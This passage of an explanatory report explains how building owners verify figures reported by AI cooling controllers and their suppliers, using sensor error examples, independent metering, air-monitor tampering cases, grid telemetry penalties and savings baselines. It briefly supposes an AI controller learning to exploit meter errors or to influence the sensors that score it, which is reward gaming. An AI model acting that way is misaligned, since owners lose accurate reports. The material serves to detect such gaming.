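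| Water flow, 40 litres a second | Meter on the same pipe | Physical state | Multiplies the water's speed by the pipe's area | Meter installer | At installation |
| Electrical power, 168 kW | Electricity meter | Physical state of the circuits it covers | Multiplies a scaled-down current back up | Electrician | Last year |
| Efficiency, 5.0 | None | Calculation | Produces the whole figure | Supplier | Not applicable |
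| Comfort compliance, 98% | Room thermostats | Share of readings within agreed limits | Leaves out hours marked as unoccupied | Supplier and building manager | Unknown |

Only three of the six reported numbers are direct measurements. The valve position looks like a fourth, but it is the commanded position, and readers cannot tell this from the page.

Efficiency here means the cooling delivered for each unit of electricity. The software calculates the cooling from the flow and from how much the water warms up on its way round the building:

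cooling = flow × 4.2 × (return temperature − supply temperature)

efficiency = cooling ÷ electrical power

If the water comes back at 12.0 °C, the cooling is 40 × 4.2 × 5.0 = 840 kW, where 4.2 is the energy in kilojoules needed to warm a litre of water by one degree. Dividing 840 by 168 gives the reported 5.0.

Now suppose all three instruments are slightly off. The true flow is 38 litres a second, the true supply temperature is 7.5 °C and the true power is 175 kW. The cooling is then 38 × 4.2 × 4.5 = 718 kW, and the true efficiency is 4.1. The report overstates it by 22%, although the flow is out by only 5%, the power by 4% and the temperature by half a degree. The temperature error contributes most because the formula uses the difference between two temperatures, and half a degree is a large part of a 4.5-degree difference. The 2 °F gap between two sensors at DeepMind's plant, about 1.1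 °C, would have more than twice the effect.

The efficiency figure also depends on the return temperature, which is not among the six, so an owner who checked every number on the page would still miss it.

All three errors in this example make the plant look better than it is. Independent errors usually cancel in part, and if the flow meter had read low, the overstatement would have been smaller. This cancellation is less dependable if the supplier scores the controller on efficiency. For instance, if the flow meter reads too high at low pump speeds, a controller that learns by trial and error may learn to run the pumps slowly. The score for DeepMind's controller counted only the plant's energy use, so a wrong flow reading could not raise it directly.

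Calibration dates matter for reading trends as well as single values. Luo and colleagues show that a chiller's temperature readings jumped when someone recalibrated the sensor. In the invented plant, correcting the supply sensor by half a degree would cut the reported efficiency from 5.0 to 4.5 overnight with no change in the machinery. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger does suddenly improve its performance, but a supplier could easily credit the improvement to the software. The owner therefore needs the dates of both sensor recalibrations and heat exchanger cleanings.

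Reported comfort compliance can change when the limits change, even if conditions in the rooms don't. At DeepMind's sites, some limits were so tight that both the learned controller and the old rules broke them, so the team worked with Trane to fix the limits. That was sensible, but compliance figures from before and after such a change measure different things. The sheet should record which limits applied and from what date.

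Published results also need to be traced to their instruments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the savings reported from the chiller plants and notes that they rest on two live field experiments rather than a broad rollout. The 13% saving is one measurement from one building, even if a buyer has seen it in the original paper, the survey and a sales brochure.

### Which figures to check first

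DeepMind's controller used 50 measurements, and a whole building can have thousands, so nobody will trace them all with equal care. The order should depend on how much money or safety depends on each figure and how far the controller can influence it.

Suppose the supplier earns a bonus when efficiency is above 4.6. The reported efficiency of 5.0 would earn the bonus, even though the true figure is 4.1. Correcting only the flow would lower the reported figure to 4.75, and correcting only the power would lower it to 4.8, so the owner would still pay. Correcting only the supply temperature would lower it to 4.5, and the owner would not. The supply sensor and the return sensor, which has the same effect on the figure, are therefore worth checking first. The controller also has some influence over the supply reading, because it chooses which chillers run, which affects how the water mixes before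 reaching the sensor.

The controller can do little to make an electricity meter inaccurate, but it can move electricity use to equipment the meter does not cover. One of the savings that Luo and colleagues describe came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. Their score covered the whole plant, so the saving was real. A meter on the chillers alone would have overstated it, and in some conditions could have shown a saving while total use went up. The owner should find out which equipment is on the metered circuit before checking the meter's accuracy.

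Comfort compliance comes next if tenants can claim money back for hot rooms. The controller strongly influences it, and the supplier helps choose which hours count. The valve position can usually wait because no payment depends on it, even though the figure comes entirely from the controller.

That changes if the valve protects people or equipment. Multiplying the two considerations would be a mistake, because a figure that the controller cannot influence would then score zero however dangerous an error might be. The level gauge at Texas City would have scored zero, since no optimiser could influence it. Figures that guard against injury belong at the top of the list regardless of money and influence, which can decide the order of the rest. For a valve, the check can be as simple as one person ordering it open and shut from the control room while another stands beside it and watches.

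## Installing a meter the controller cannot influence

Once the owner knows which figures matter most, the next job is to measure those quantities again with an independent meter. A brochure may call a meter independent because another company made it, but that settles very little. Independence depends on five separate questions:

- Who owns the meter? The owner can usually replace it, reset its scaling or take it away when a contract ends.
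- Where does it sit? The position determines which equipment it covers, who can reach it, and whether the controller can alter the conditions around it, as with the thermostat near the corner vent.
- How do its data travel? A correct reading that passes through the supplier's software on its way to the owner is a self-report again.
- Who calibrates it? A technician can shift every later reading with one correction.
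- Who chooses which readings count? Somebody decides which hours enter the average and what to do about missing ones.

One weak safeguard can make a meter's reports misleading even when the other four are sound. Suppose an owner buys meters for a chiller's power and cooling, locks them in a cupboard, sends their data over a mobile connection and pays an outside laboratory to calibrate them, but the contract lets the supplier leave out hours of "abnormal operation". In one month the chiller runs for 300 hours at steady power. For 240 of them it delivers 6 units of cooling per unit of electricity, and for the other 60 it delivers only 3. The true monthly efficiency is 5.4. If the supplier classes the 60 bad hours as abnormal, the report shows 6.0, although every reading was correct.

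Something similar may have happened with official air monitors in the United States. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a Jersey City monitor that people suspected had been shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. They found that its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with pollution alerts. They also tested more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. This evidence is statistical, so it doesn't prove that anyone switched off a particular monitor on purpose.

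### Kinds of meter

An accuracy class is the error limit a standard sets for a meter. A class 0.5 electricity meter, for example, should stay within about 0.5% of the true value under normal test conditions. NYISO, which runs New York's power grid, defines "revenue quality" real-time metering as metering that satisfies ANSI C12, the US standards for billing meters. On large circuits, the meter also needs current transformers, which scale the current down to a level it can handle but add their own error.

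The costs below are rough orders of magnitude, because an electrician's time often costs more than the instrument.

| Option | Cost to the owner | Typical accuracy | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | Little or nothing extra | Class 0.2 to 1 | Cannot separate one machine from the rest of the site |
| Submeter on one circuit | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Class 0.2 to 1, plus the transformers' error | Anything on another circuit |
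| Temporary logger | Tens to hundreds of dollars, plus visits | A few per cent for clamp-on power; a few tenths of a degree for temperature | Other seasons, and everything after it leaves |
| Sensor wired outside the control network | Tens to hundreds of dollars, plus a cable or mobile link | A few tenths of a degree for temperature | Conditions away from that one point |
| Remote or satellite measurement | Data often free, analysis expensive | No accuracy class; much coarser than the others | Indoor conditions and small changes |

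A billing meter does well on all five questions because the utility owns, maintains and reads it, but it is often too coarse. If cooling takes 15% of a building's electricity, a 10% improvement in the cooling plant changes the total by 1.5%, which a warm week or a new tenant could hide. The meter is much more useful for checking demand response. The European platform described by the IEA offers an average of 8 kilowatts per building, and a drop that large should be visible in most buildings' quarter-hourly readings.

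A submeter is usually the better choice for a chiller or a battery. But installers may connect it to the building management system for convenience, and its data then pass through the software that the owner wanted to check.

A temporary logger is a cheap way to check a permanent instrument, and portable equipment for measuring car exhaust works on the same principle. However, the system may be operated differently once the logger is removed. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study US areas where official air quality measurements were scheduled only once every six days. The air was significantly worse on the days without measurements.

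Satellites are almost immune to local interference, but their data may not be independent of the ground instruments. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, used satellite-based estimates to check Chinese air monitors. They rejected a more detailed dataset because its makers had built it partly from the monitors' readings. An owner who buys an "independent" dashboard has the same problem if it imports its temperatures from the building management system.

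### China's air monitors before and after automation

China's experience shows how much a direct data link can change a reported figure. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings from its own air monitor. These were typically higher than the official statistics, which the public began to doubt. At the time, local environmental bureaus collected the official readings and passed them to the central government, which did not validate them. The central government also judged local leaders partly on air quality, so reporting lower pollution could help their careers.

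From 2012, the government automated the network city by city, so that stations sent their readings to the centre in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) used the exact switching dates for 123 cities with 654 stations to compare reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Automating a station does not change the air around it, so a sudden jump in reported pollution at the switch suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

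They concentrated on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher for at least a year. The instruments and measurement method had not changed, but the data now travelled by a different route, and local officials had much less scope to leave out high-pollution hours or report a lower number. The version published in 2022 reports the same 35% increase.

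Greenstone and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

- The air might really have become dirtier. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, however, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities.
- The weather might have changed. The researchers found no sudden change in any of their weather measures.
- Cities could switch before their deadline, and might have picked a convenient date. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. Both deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution is near its peak, which may explain part of the difference.
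- The new system required at least 20 hours of data for a daily PM10 figure, up from 12. This change alone did not produce the jump.

The other pollutants provide a further check. More than 90% of the time, PM10 determined the pollution index the government used to judge cities, so officials had little to gain from lowering the readings for other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

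Together, these tests make widespread underreporting very likely, but it wasn't universal. Of the 74 cities with enough data to judge individually, 33 showed a statistically significant rise. Underreporting tended to be greater in poorer cities and in those with more actual pollution. Automation also let the centre compare nearby stations automatically and control equipment remotely, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the data link alone. Still, a building owner with a decent sensor might gain more from a separate data link than from a more accurate sensor.

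### What automation left open

A direct data link does not prevent tampering with the air that reaches the instrument. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises a criminal case about a monitoring station in Xi'an. The station was under state control, a company from another city maintained it, and it sent its readings to the national centre every hour. When the station moved to a university roof in February 2016, one defendant obtained a key and memorised the monitors' password. He and others then repeatedly entered the station and blocked its samplers with cotton yarn, which lowered the readings.

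The national centre noticed unusually low figures during an audit on 5 March 2016. That evening, the station's reported PM10 fell 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose 14%, from 316 to 361. The government had already used the false data in its rankings of 74 cities. In June 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, a 2018 China Daily report by Zou Shuo, describes later convictions in Shanxi province for tampering with monitoring equipment. Those jailed included the former head of environmental protection in the city of Linfen.

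The Xi'an station would have done well on four of the five questions. It failed on location, because people with an interest in the result could reach the sampler. Two of the defendants also went back to delete surveillance footage. It would have been sensible to send that footage off site, as the station did with its pollution readings every hour. An AI controller can't enter a room, but the corner vent affected the thermostat much as the tampering affected the sampler, without anybody going in. Checking a meter's position therefore means checking what the equipment can do to it as well as who can reach it.

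The maintenance contractor can also be a weak point. In 2016 China's environment ministry handed nearly all its monitoring stations to six private firms. To keep the firms from growing close to local officials, the ministry paid the running costs and gave each firm areas in several provinces. But cities could still buy other services from the firm that maintained their monitors. Fisman and colleagues found that the chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The rise came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

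After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, according to Fisman and colleagues' 2025 draft. Their May 2026 slides report a 6% fall in fine particles. The satellite estimates did not change significantly, and Fisman and colleagues conclude that the cities and firms were implicitly colluding. The evidence is weaker than in the automation study. Satellite and ground readings are only loosely correlated, so a real improvement of a few per cent would be much harder to detect from space than one of 35%. The drop in penalties for polluters near the stations fits the collusion theory, but nobody observed the firms altering readings. As a simple precaution, a building owner can still ask what else the calibration company sells to the controller's supplier, and ask the same about auditors.

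### Grid telemetry and settlement meters

Grid operators have separated the two kinds of data for much longer than building owners have. They balance supply and demand using telemetry that power plants and batteries send every few seconds, and they calculate payments from settlement meters, which record the energy delivered over each interval. ISO New England's *Video outlines metering, telemetry for distributed energy resource aggregations* (2026) presents them as distinct requirements even for groups of small devices such as home batteries. In Texas, ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2024) explicitly excludes measurements for local monitoring and control from its standards for settlement meters. (ERCOT is the state's main grid operator.)

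ERCOT's metering rules (2025) cover all five questions well. The local wires company, which doesn't sell the power, installs and controls the meter at an approved metering point. Its trained inspector supervises installation and maintenance. ERCOT collects the data directly from the meter, then validates them and fills any gaps. Generators must also have a backup meter of the same quality at the same point. The *Specification for Remote Telemetry of Interconnections* from CenterPoint Energy, a Texas wires company, also bars live settlement-meter readings from the company's control-system link to the customer. The rule may have another purpose, but a controller that never receives a meter's readings can't easily learn which of its actions shift them.

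An operator can check telemetry against a settlement meter by converting average power to energy. If a plant's telemetry averages 100 megawatts over a quarter of an hour, the plant should have delivered 25 megawatt-hours. If the settlement meter records 23.5, the telemetry was about 6% above the meter reading. Some of this gap may be legitimate. For instance, the plant may measure its output at the generator, while the settlement meter sits beyond a transformer that loses some energy and the pumps and fans that use some. These differences should be fairly steady, so a gap that appears only when prices are high is worth investigating.

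Even a settlement meter can rely on self-reported data. A large battery uses power for its own cooling and electronics, and ERCOT settles this auxiliary load differently from the energy that charges the battery. If the battery's design makes it impractical to meter this load separately, the owner may calculate it from internal sensors and send the result to the wires company's meter. Understating the load could save the owner money, so ERCOT requires a yearly statement from a company officer and an independent engineer's audit. The audit must confirm that the calculation doesn't understate the load and consider whether the sensors have become less accurate. The February 2026 edition of ERCOT's guide still includes a form for the officer's statement.

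More seriously, settlement meters record only what a plant delivered, not what it could have delivered. In Texas, each plant continuously reports the maximum output it can sustain, and ERCOT, the grid operator, pays for some of the capacity that plants hold in reserve. A plant that is producing 300 megawatts and reports a maximum of 400 appears to have 100 megawatts in reserve. If frozen equipment has cut its real maximum to 320, it has only 20, but the settlement meter correctly records an output of 300 either way.

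This kind of error led to an overpayment of about $28.2 million during the winter storm of February 2021. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Settlement Agreement Relating to Tenaska Power Services Co.'s Alleged Violations* (2025), Tenaska sent ERCOT incorrect maximum outputs for several plants while reserve payments were very high. It also reported two broken or closed turbines as available, which brought in another $71,000. The commission ordered Tenaska to return both amounts and added a penalty of $353,500 for these and other violations.

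Tenaska did not own the plants and was passing on values their operators had supplied. Before any regulator acted, it asked to give back the payments linked to the incorrect maximums, but ERCOT's dispute process had no way to return them to the market. The order describes no deliberate deception by Tenaska, so careless errors in telemetry can evidently be as expensive as deliberate ones. In a smaller case, the Odessa American's *Public Utility Commission of Texas assesses nearly $425,000 in penalties* reports that a city-owned utility repaid about $24,900 over inaccurate telemetry.

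Batteries raise the same problem, because a meter at the grid connection does not directly measure how much energy is left inside. In August 2024, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, settled a case about a 40-megawatt-hour battery in Vista, California. Utility Dive reports that FERC's staff accused the owner of submitting inaccurate starting charge levels with its bids over 33 days in the summer of 2022. The owner neither admitted nor denied this, but paid a $1 million penalty and returned about $1.7 million. The alleged errors were in market bids rather than live telemetry, but the grid operator was still relying on the owner's account.

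Information about a plant's availability also comes partly from its owner. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* lists an April 2026 settlement in which the energy company Terra-Gen agreed to pay a $4.95 million penalty. FERC had investigated whether the company avoided having to reduce output at two California sites by disconnecting them from automatic control or claiming unjustified outages. A settlement meter would accurately record the output in such a case, but it could not show whether an outage was genuine. To check a claimed maximum output or a claimed outage, somebody has to order the plant to run or inspect it in person.

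### A chiller with a reported efficiency of 7.0

In a building, the owner can often measure both the input and the output. Suppose a chiller cools 50 kilograms of water a second by 5 °C. At 4.187 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, the cooling is:

50 × 4.187 × 5 = 1,047 kW

The controller reports that the chiller is using 150 kW of electricity. The owner's new submeter shows 190 kW. Dividing the cooling by each gives two different efficiencies:

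reported: 1,047 ÷ 150 = 7.0

independent: 1,047 ÷ 190 = 5.5

The reported efficiency is 27% higher. Over 3,000 running hours a year, a 40 kW gap comes to 120,000 kilowatt-hours. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $14,400, which is probably more than the submeter cost.

Ordinary inaccuracy in the power meters can't explain the gap. If each meter is accurate to 1%, the controller's reading implies a true value between 148.5 and 151.5 kW, and the submeter's implies one between about 188 and 192 kW. The ranges would meet only if both meters were wrong by almost 12%, in opposite directions. Errors in the flow or temperature measurements can't explain the gap either, because both efficiencies use the same cooling figure.

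Those errors do affect how far the owner can trust the 5.5. Suppose the flow is accurate to 2%, the temperature difference to 3% and the submeter to 1%. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(2² + 3² + 1²) = 3.7%

The efficiency is then 5.5 ± 0.2. Even with all three errors at the limits that give the highest efficiency, it would be only about 5.8.

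If the flow and temperature readings still come from the controller, the owner has checked only half of the calculation. The two sensors at DeepMind's plant differed by 1.1 °C. With an error of that size, water reported to be cooling by 5 °C would really be cooling by 3.9 or 6.1 °C, and the true efficiency would be 4.3 or 6.7. The owner should therefore also put temporary loggers on the supply and return pipes, after comparing the loggers with each other in the same water.

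A mistake in the installation could easily explain the 40 kW. The software calculates power using the ratio by which the current transformers scale down the current. If the installer fitted transformers with a ratio of 500 to 5 but entered 400 to 5, the controller would show 152 kW when the true figure was 190 kW. An electrician can check this by comparing the label on the transformers with the setting in the software. The owner's submeter could have the opposite fault, so its transformers need the same check.

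The two meters may also cover different equipment. The controller's 150 kW might be the compressor alone, while the submeter's circuit also feeds 40 kW of pumps and fans. Both readings would then be right, and the dispute would be about how the contract defines efficiency. Someone can test whether the meters cover the same equipment by switching off one fan for a few minutes, if the plant can safely spare it, and seeing whether both readings fall.

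## Checking claimed savings against a baseline

The owner's submeter can settle how much electricity the chiller used last month, but a claimed saving also depends on the baseline, which no meter can record. Romberger (2017), in *Chapter 19*, of a US collection of methods for evaluating efficiency programmes, gives the usual formula for heating and cooling controls:

saving = earlier use − later use ± routine adjustments ± non-routine adjustments

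Routine adjustments account for conditions that always vary, such as weather and occupancy. Non-routine adjustments account for changes that nobody expected when the project began, such as new insulation. The baseline is the energy use from before the project, corrected by both kinds of adjustment. Meters measure only the energy use before and after the project, so most disputes about savings concern the adjustments.

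### Comparing use before and after

Suppose an office used 90 megawatt-hours in July last year and 60 this July, after a supplier installed an AI controller. The supplier reports a saving of 30, or 33%. But this July was cooler. An analyst takes the monthly bills from before the installation and fits a line relating electricity use to cooling degree-days, which measure how far and for how long the outdoor temperature exceeded a chosen level:

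monthly use = 40 + 0.2 × degree-days

Last July had 250 degree-days, for which the line gives 90. This July had 150, for which it gives 70, so the weather explains 20 of the 30 megawatt-hours. A tenant also moved out in June, and that floor used to take about 6 a month. This leaves:

90 − 60 − 20 − 6 = 4 megawatt-hours

That is about 6% of the adjusted baseline of 64.

This method, called regression, assumes that the line would have kept describing the building's consumption if nobody had changed the controls, and that the analyst knows about every other change. A supplier who earns a share of the savings may propose a favourable baseline year, and has more reason to mention a new tenant who raised consumption than a departing one who lowered it. The owner can limit this by fixing the baseline period and the list of adjustments in the contract, and by keeping a log of tenants, opening hours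 and new equipment.

Even a careful analysis may be inconclusive. Romberger warns that a saving is typically detectable in whole-building data only if it exceeds 10% of a year's use, so the 6% above could be due to chance. Metering the affected equipment before and after the change is more accurate, but evaluators rarely do it, partly because someone has to install the meters well before the new controls. Evaluators often choose their method based on how the savings were originally calculated in the forecast, so the check can repeat the forecast's errors.

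Some researchers replace the old bills with a computer simulation of the building under its old controls. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of this and other shortcuts. The researchers reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests in real buildings, and judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could make the savings unreliable. The table shows average energy savings in commercial buildings, with longer tests counting for more. Each row leaves out the tests that failed the check in the row above.

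| Design choice | Average saving with the safer choice | Average saving with the riskier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline measured or simulated | 17% measured (66 tests) | 23% simulated (14 tests) |
| Whole building or part of it | 13% whole (26 tests) | 27% part (40 tests) |
| At least a week or less | 15% longer (24 tests) | 41% shorter (4 tests) |

Only the comparison between whole and partial control had enough tests for a statistical check, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 41% figure comes from only four tests. The buildings also differed, so measurement error does not explain all of the gaps.

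Simulated baselines are risky because even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more, according to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024). That error is as large as a typical saving. Researchers also tune the models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues point out that this lets them "put a thumb on the scale", perhaps without realising it. A supplier who builds the model can do the same and has more money at stake.

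Short tests can mislead because walls and furniture store heat. A controller that lets rooms cool down during a five-day winter test draws on heat that the old controls stored there. The old controls have to replace that heat after the test, and the test doesn't count the energy they use to do it. The effect usually fades within days, so it matters much less in a month-long test.

Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval, the range in which the true saving probably lies. Without one, a buyer can't tell whether a 12% saving might be zero. The tests that passed all three checks still showed average energy savings of 15% in commercial buildings and 22% in homes, so advanced control often saves energy. A supplier who promises 40% is claiming far more than either average.

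Reviews can also give supplier figures more authority than they deserve. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, a 2026 conference paper by Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, collected before-and-after results from 17 projects that reprogrammed buildings' ventilation controls. The new programs followed a published industry guideline and used no machine learning. Savings in heating and cooling energy ranged from 2% to 49%, with a median of 18%. Most of the paper's authors work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but the people who carried out the projects supplied the savings figures, and the authors did not independently assess them.

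Deshpande and colleagues also had to convert different kinds of measurements into one percentage. When they didn't know a boiler's efficiency, they assumed 80%, although they cite field measurements as low as 33 to 50%. For nine sites, they used national survey averages to divide the electricity between fans and cooling. For five others, they used only fan electricity, so those percentages appear to describe fans alone. If fans use a fifth of a building's heating and cooling energy, a 25% saving on fans is only 5% of the total. The 18% median is a reasonable first guess for similar projects, but an owner shouldn't use it to confirm a supplier's claim, because it is calculated from such claims.

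### Heat from the room next door

Testing a new controller in a few rooms before paying for the whole building can greatly overstate the saving, as the 27% and 13% in the table suggest. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) explain why and calculate the error in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, 46 reported controlling only part of a building, and none of these explicitly counted the heat that the controlled rooms drew from neighbouring rooms.

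The example is a simulated building in Indiana during five very cold days in December 2022. A new controller runs one quarter of the floor area, and the old controls keep the rest at a constant temperature. The controlled quarter has 30 square metres each of outside and inside wall. The outside walls are better insulated, so they let through 45 watts per degree of temperature difference, compared with 90 watts for the inside walls.

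Suppose the controller lets its quarter cool by 1 °C:

- The quarter loses 45 watts less to the outdoors.
- It also receives 90 watts more from the rest of the building, so its own heating falls by 135 watts.
- The heating in the rest of the building has to rise by 90 watts to keep those rooms at the same temperature.
- The building as a whole therefore saves 45 watts, a third of what the controlled quarter's meter shows.

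The overstatement is 90 watts and the true saving is 45. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the error ratio depends only on the walls:

overstatement ÷ true saving = heat flow per degree to neighbours ÷ heat flow per degree to outdoors = 90 ÷ 45 = 2

The simulation, which used electricity prices that varied during the day, came close to this.

| Part of the building | Heating cost, old controls | Heating cost with the new controller | Change |
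|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Other three quarters | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

Someone who looked only at the controlled quarter would report a saving of $1.83, or 18%. The true saving was 62 cents, or 1.5% of the building's heating cost. The overstatement of $1.21 is 195% of the true saving, compared with the 200% the formula predicts.

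The error grows as a room's share of outside wall shrinks. For a room with no outside wall, the formula divides by zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious. The error disappears for a room that shares no walls with its neighbours, because it is in effect a separate building.

Khabbazi and Kircher have not yet tested the result in a real building. Their proof assumes that heat flow is proportional to temperature difference, which is approximately true in most buildings, and does not cover savings in peak demand. The error may be small in some of the 46 papers, because the controlled areas were large and well insulated from the rest of the building.

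The paper also offers a correction that calculates the true saving from room temperatures and the heat flow through the walls, without an energy baseline, but that heat flow is hard to estimate. The correction also needs the temperature the room would have had under the old controls, which is easy to know only if those controls held a fixed setpoint. If the thermostat reads too low during a winter trial, the calculated saving will be too high, so the temperatures also need an independent check.

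It is simpler to meter the whole building's heating and cooling during the trial, or to run the trial in a separate building. An owner can also ask which area an advertised saving covers. R-Zero's 30% saving in hospital offices came from a system that put empty zones into standby, so it matters whether the figure covers those zones or the whole site.

### Alternating the controller with the old rules

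DeepMind's controller achieved its 9% and 13% savings in a test with a stronger design. The learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the same chiller plant on alternate days for about three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on every day of the week once every two weeks. The baseline was measured on the same plant rather than simulated.

This design assumes that one day's control does not affect the next day's energy use, so Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads (the amount of heat the plant had to remove). They then compared the two controllers within each group and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

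Two hours seems short when walls can store heat for days, but sorting by load provides some protection. If the learned controller left the building warm, the next day's extra cooling would appear as a higher load, and the analysis would compare those hours with other high-load hours. This works only if the load readings are equally accurate under both controllers.

Luo and colleagues also do not specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, which can change the result. Suppose a plant spends 70% of its time at low load, where the learned controller cuts power from 100 to 85 kW, and 30% at high load, where it cuts power from 300 to 285 kW. The savings are 15% and 5%, and their time-weighted average is 12%. But the plant's average power falls from 160 to 145 kW, which is only 9.4%. Their controller saved a larger percentage at low loads and in cooler weather, so averaging percentages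 would have overstated the energy saved.

The companies improved Trane's rules before the trial, so the learned controller had to beat a better baseline than most plants would offer. Another supplier could easily leave a known fault in the old rules and take credit for the difference. An owner should therefore have someone tune the existing controls before any trial, and tuning alone may provide much of the promised saving.

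The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the saving over a full year could be higher or lower. The cumulative saving grew during the trial, so a figure from the final month alone would be higher than the figure for the whole trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller was learning, that engineers had fixed its software or that autumn weather gave it more room to improve. They all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and they give the 9% and 13% savings without a margin of error.

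The algorithm grew out of a system that cools Google's own data centres, for which there is less public evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* requires a public primary source showing that a learned controller ran the data centres before it counts them as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning.

An owner can copy this design in a single building if the old rules are still available. The owner, not the supplier, should set the schedule and the rules for excluding hours, and should take the energy figures from an independent meter.

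### Randomised trials of thermostats

With hundreds of buildings, researchers can randomly choose which ones get the new controller and use the rest as the baseline. Weather, prices and habits then affect both groups similarly, so researchers don't have to track every change in each building. The groups must stay comparable, so a supplier could bias the result by dropping buildings with disappointing results after the assignment.

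*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analyses two such trials in California, covering 1,385 households that volunteered in 2012 and 2013. Half were offered a Honeywell smart thermostat with free professional installation, and the others kept their old thermostats. ETCC's *Smart Thermostat Field Assessment*, a utility project page for what appears to be the same study, lists 1,388 volunteers, so very few were lost between the random draw and the analysis.

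The energy data came from the utility's own meters, not from the thermostat or its makers. It covered 18 months, with hourly readings for electricity and daily readings for gas. About 73% of the households offered a thermostat had one installed, and the analysis adjusted for those that didn't. The thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant. Engineers had forecast savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas for similar California homes.

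The reason may be that households overrode their programmed temperatures about 1.7 times a day, according to the thermostats' logs, usually with a setting that used more energy. When Brandon and colleagues compared households that chose efficient settings with the control group, the savings roughly matched the forecasts. But these households had selected themselves and might have used less energy anyway, so the researchers caution against treating the comparison as proof that the settings caused the savings.

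The study also compares its results with manufacturers' claims. In 2019 ecobee advertised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling, and Nest advertised 10 to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. These percentages exclude lights and appliances, so the savings would be a smaller share of the whole bill. Ecobee's baseline was a home kept at a constant temperature, although many people turn their heating down at night without a smart thermostat. Nest based its figures on an internal study that compared early buyers with people who had joined only an energy-monitoring programme, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

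The comparison is imperfect because the trials tested a Honeywell device rather than either of those brands, and newer thermostats have extra features, such as using a phone's location to detect that everyone has left. Brandon and colleagues also cite two more careful studies, not randomised in the same way, that found savings of roughly 1 to 6%. The trials show that an advertised saving can disappear when ordinary people use a device, but other smart thermostats may still save energy.

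A later experiment found a large effect from a thermostat feature that cools the home before electricity gets expensive and lets it get warmer while prices are high. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,133 ecobee thermostats in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity on summer weekday afternoons. The researchers assigned households to the two groups themselves. In August 2019, ecobee encouraged 1,319 households to turn on a package that included the feature and left the other 814 alone.

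Only 367 of the encouraged households activated the feature. Across all encouraged households, air conditioners ran 1.7 minutes less per hour during the expensive period, which implies a reduction of about 7.3 minutes for households that used the feature. Control households averaged 8.25 minutes, so Blonz and colleagues describe the effect as an 88% cut. The 7.3-minute estimate is imprecise, with an error range of about 5 to 9.6 minutes. The 88% is also the effect on users of the feature divided by the average for all control households, who may have used their air conditioning differently from those users.

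The energy figures are less certain than the run times because they weren't metered. The researchers took the run times self-reported by the thermostats and converted them into savings of 1.6 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours per day, depending on the assumed efficiency of the air conditioners. Random assignment gives some protection against recording errors, since an error that affected both groups equally would largely cancel out, but it doesn't show how much electricity a particular air conditioner used.

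The two studies are compatible. Brandon and colleagues measured the effect on total electricity and gas use over many months, while Blonz and colleagues measured air conditioning on summer weekdays among people who already owned a smart thermostat. A supplier could quote the 88% figure accurately and still mislead a buyer who took it for a reduction in the yearly bill.

### Payment for using less than a baseline

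A grid operator that pays customers for demand response usually estimates each customer's baseline from past use and pays for the difference between the baseline and the metered load. If a factory's baseline is 10 megawatts and it uses 7, the operator pays for a 3-megawatt reduction. But if planned maintenance would have cut the factory's use to 8 anyway, only 1 megawatt of that reduction came from the payment.

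New England's grid operator paid Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, for reducing its purchases from the grid below a customer baseline. FERC's enforcement staff alleged that the mill had run its own generator less than usual while the operator was setting the baseline, which inflated the baseline by making the mill's normal purchases look larger. If so, part of the later "reductions" came from running the generator normally again. The investigation ended with a settlement in June 2016.

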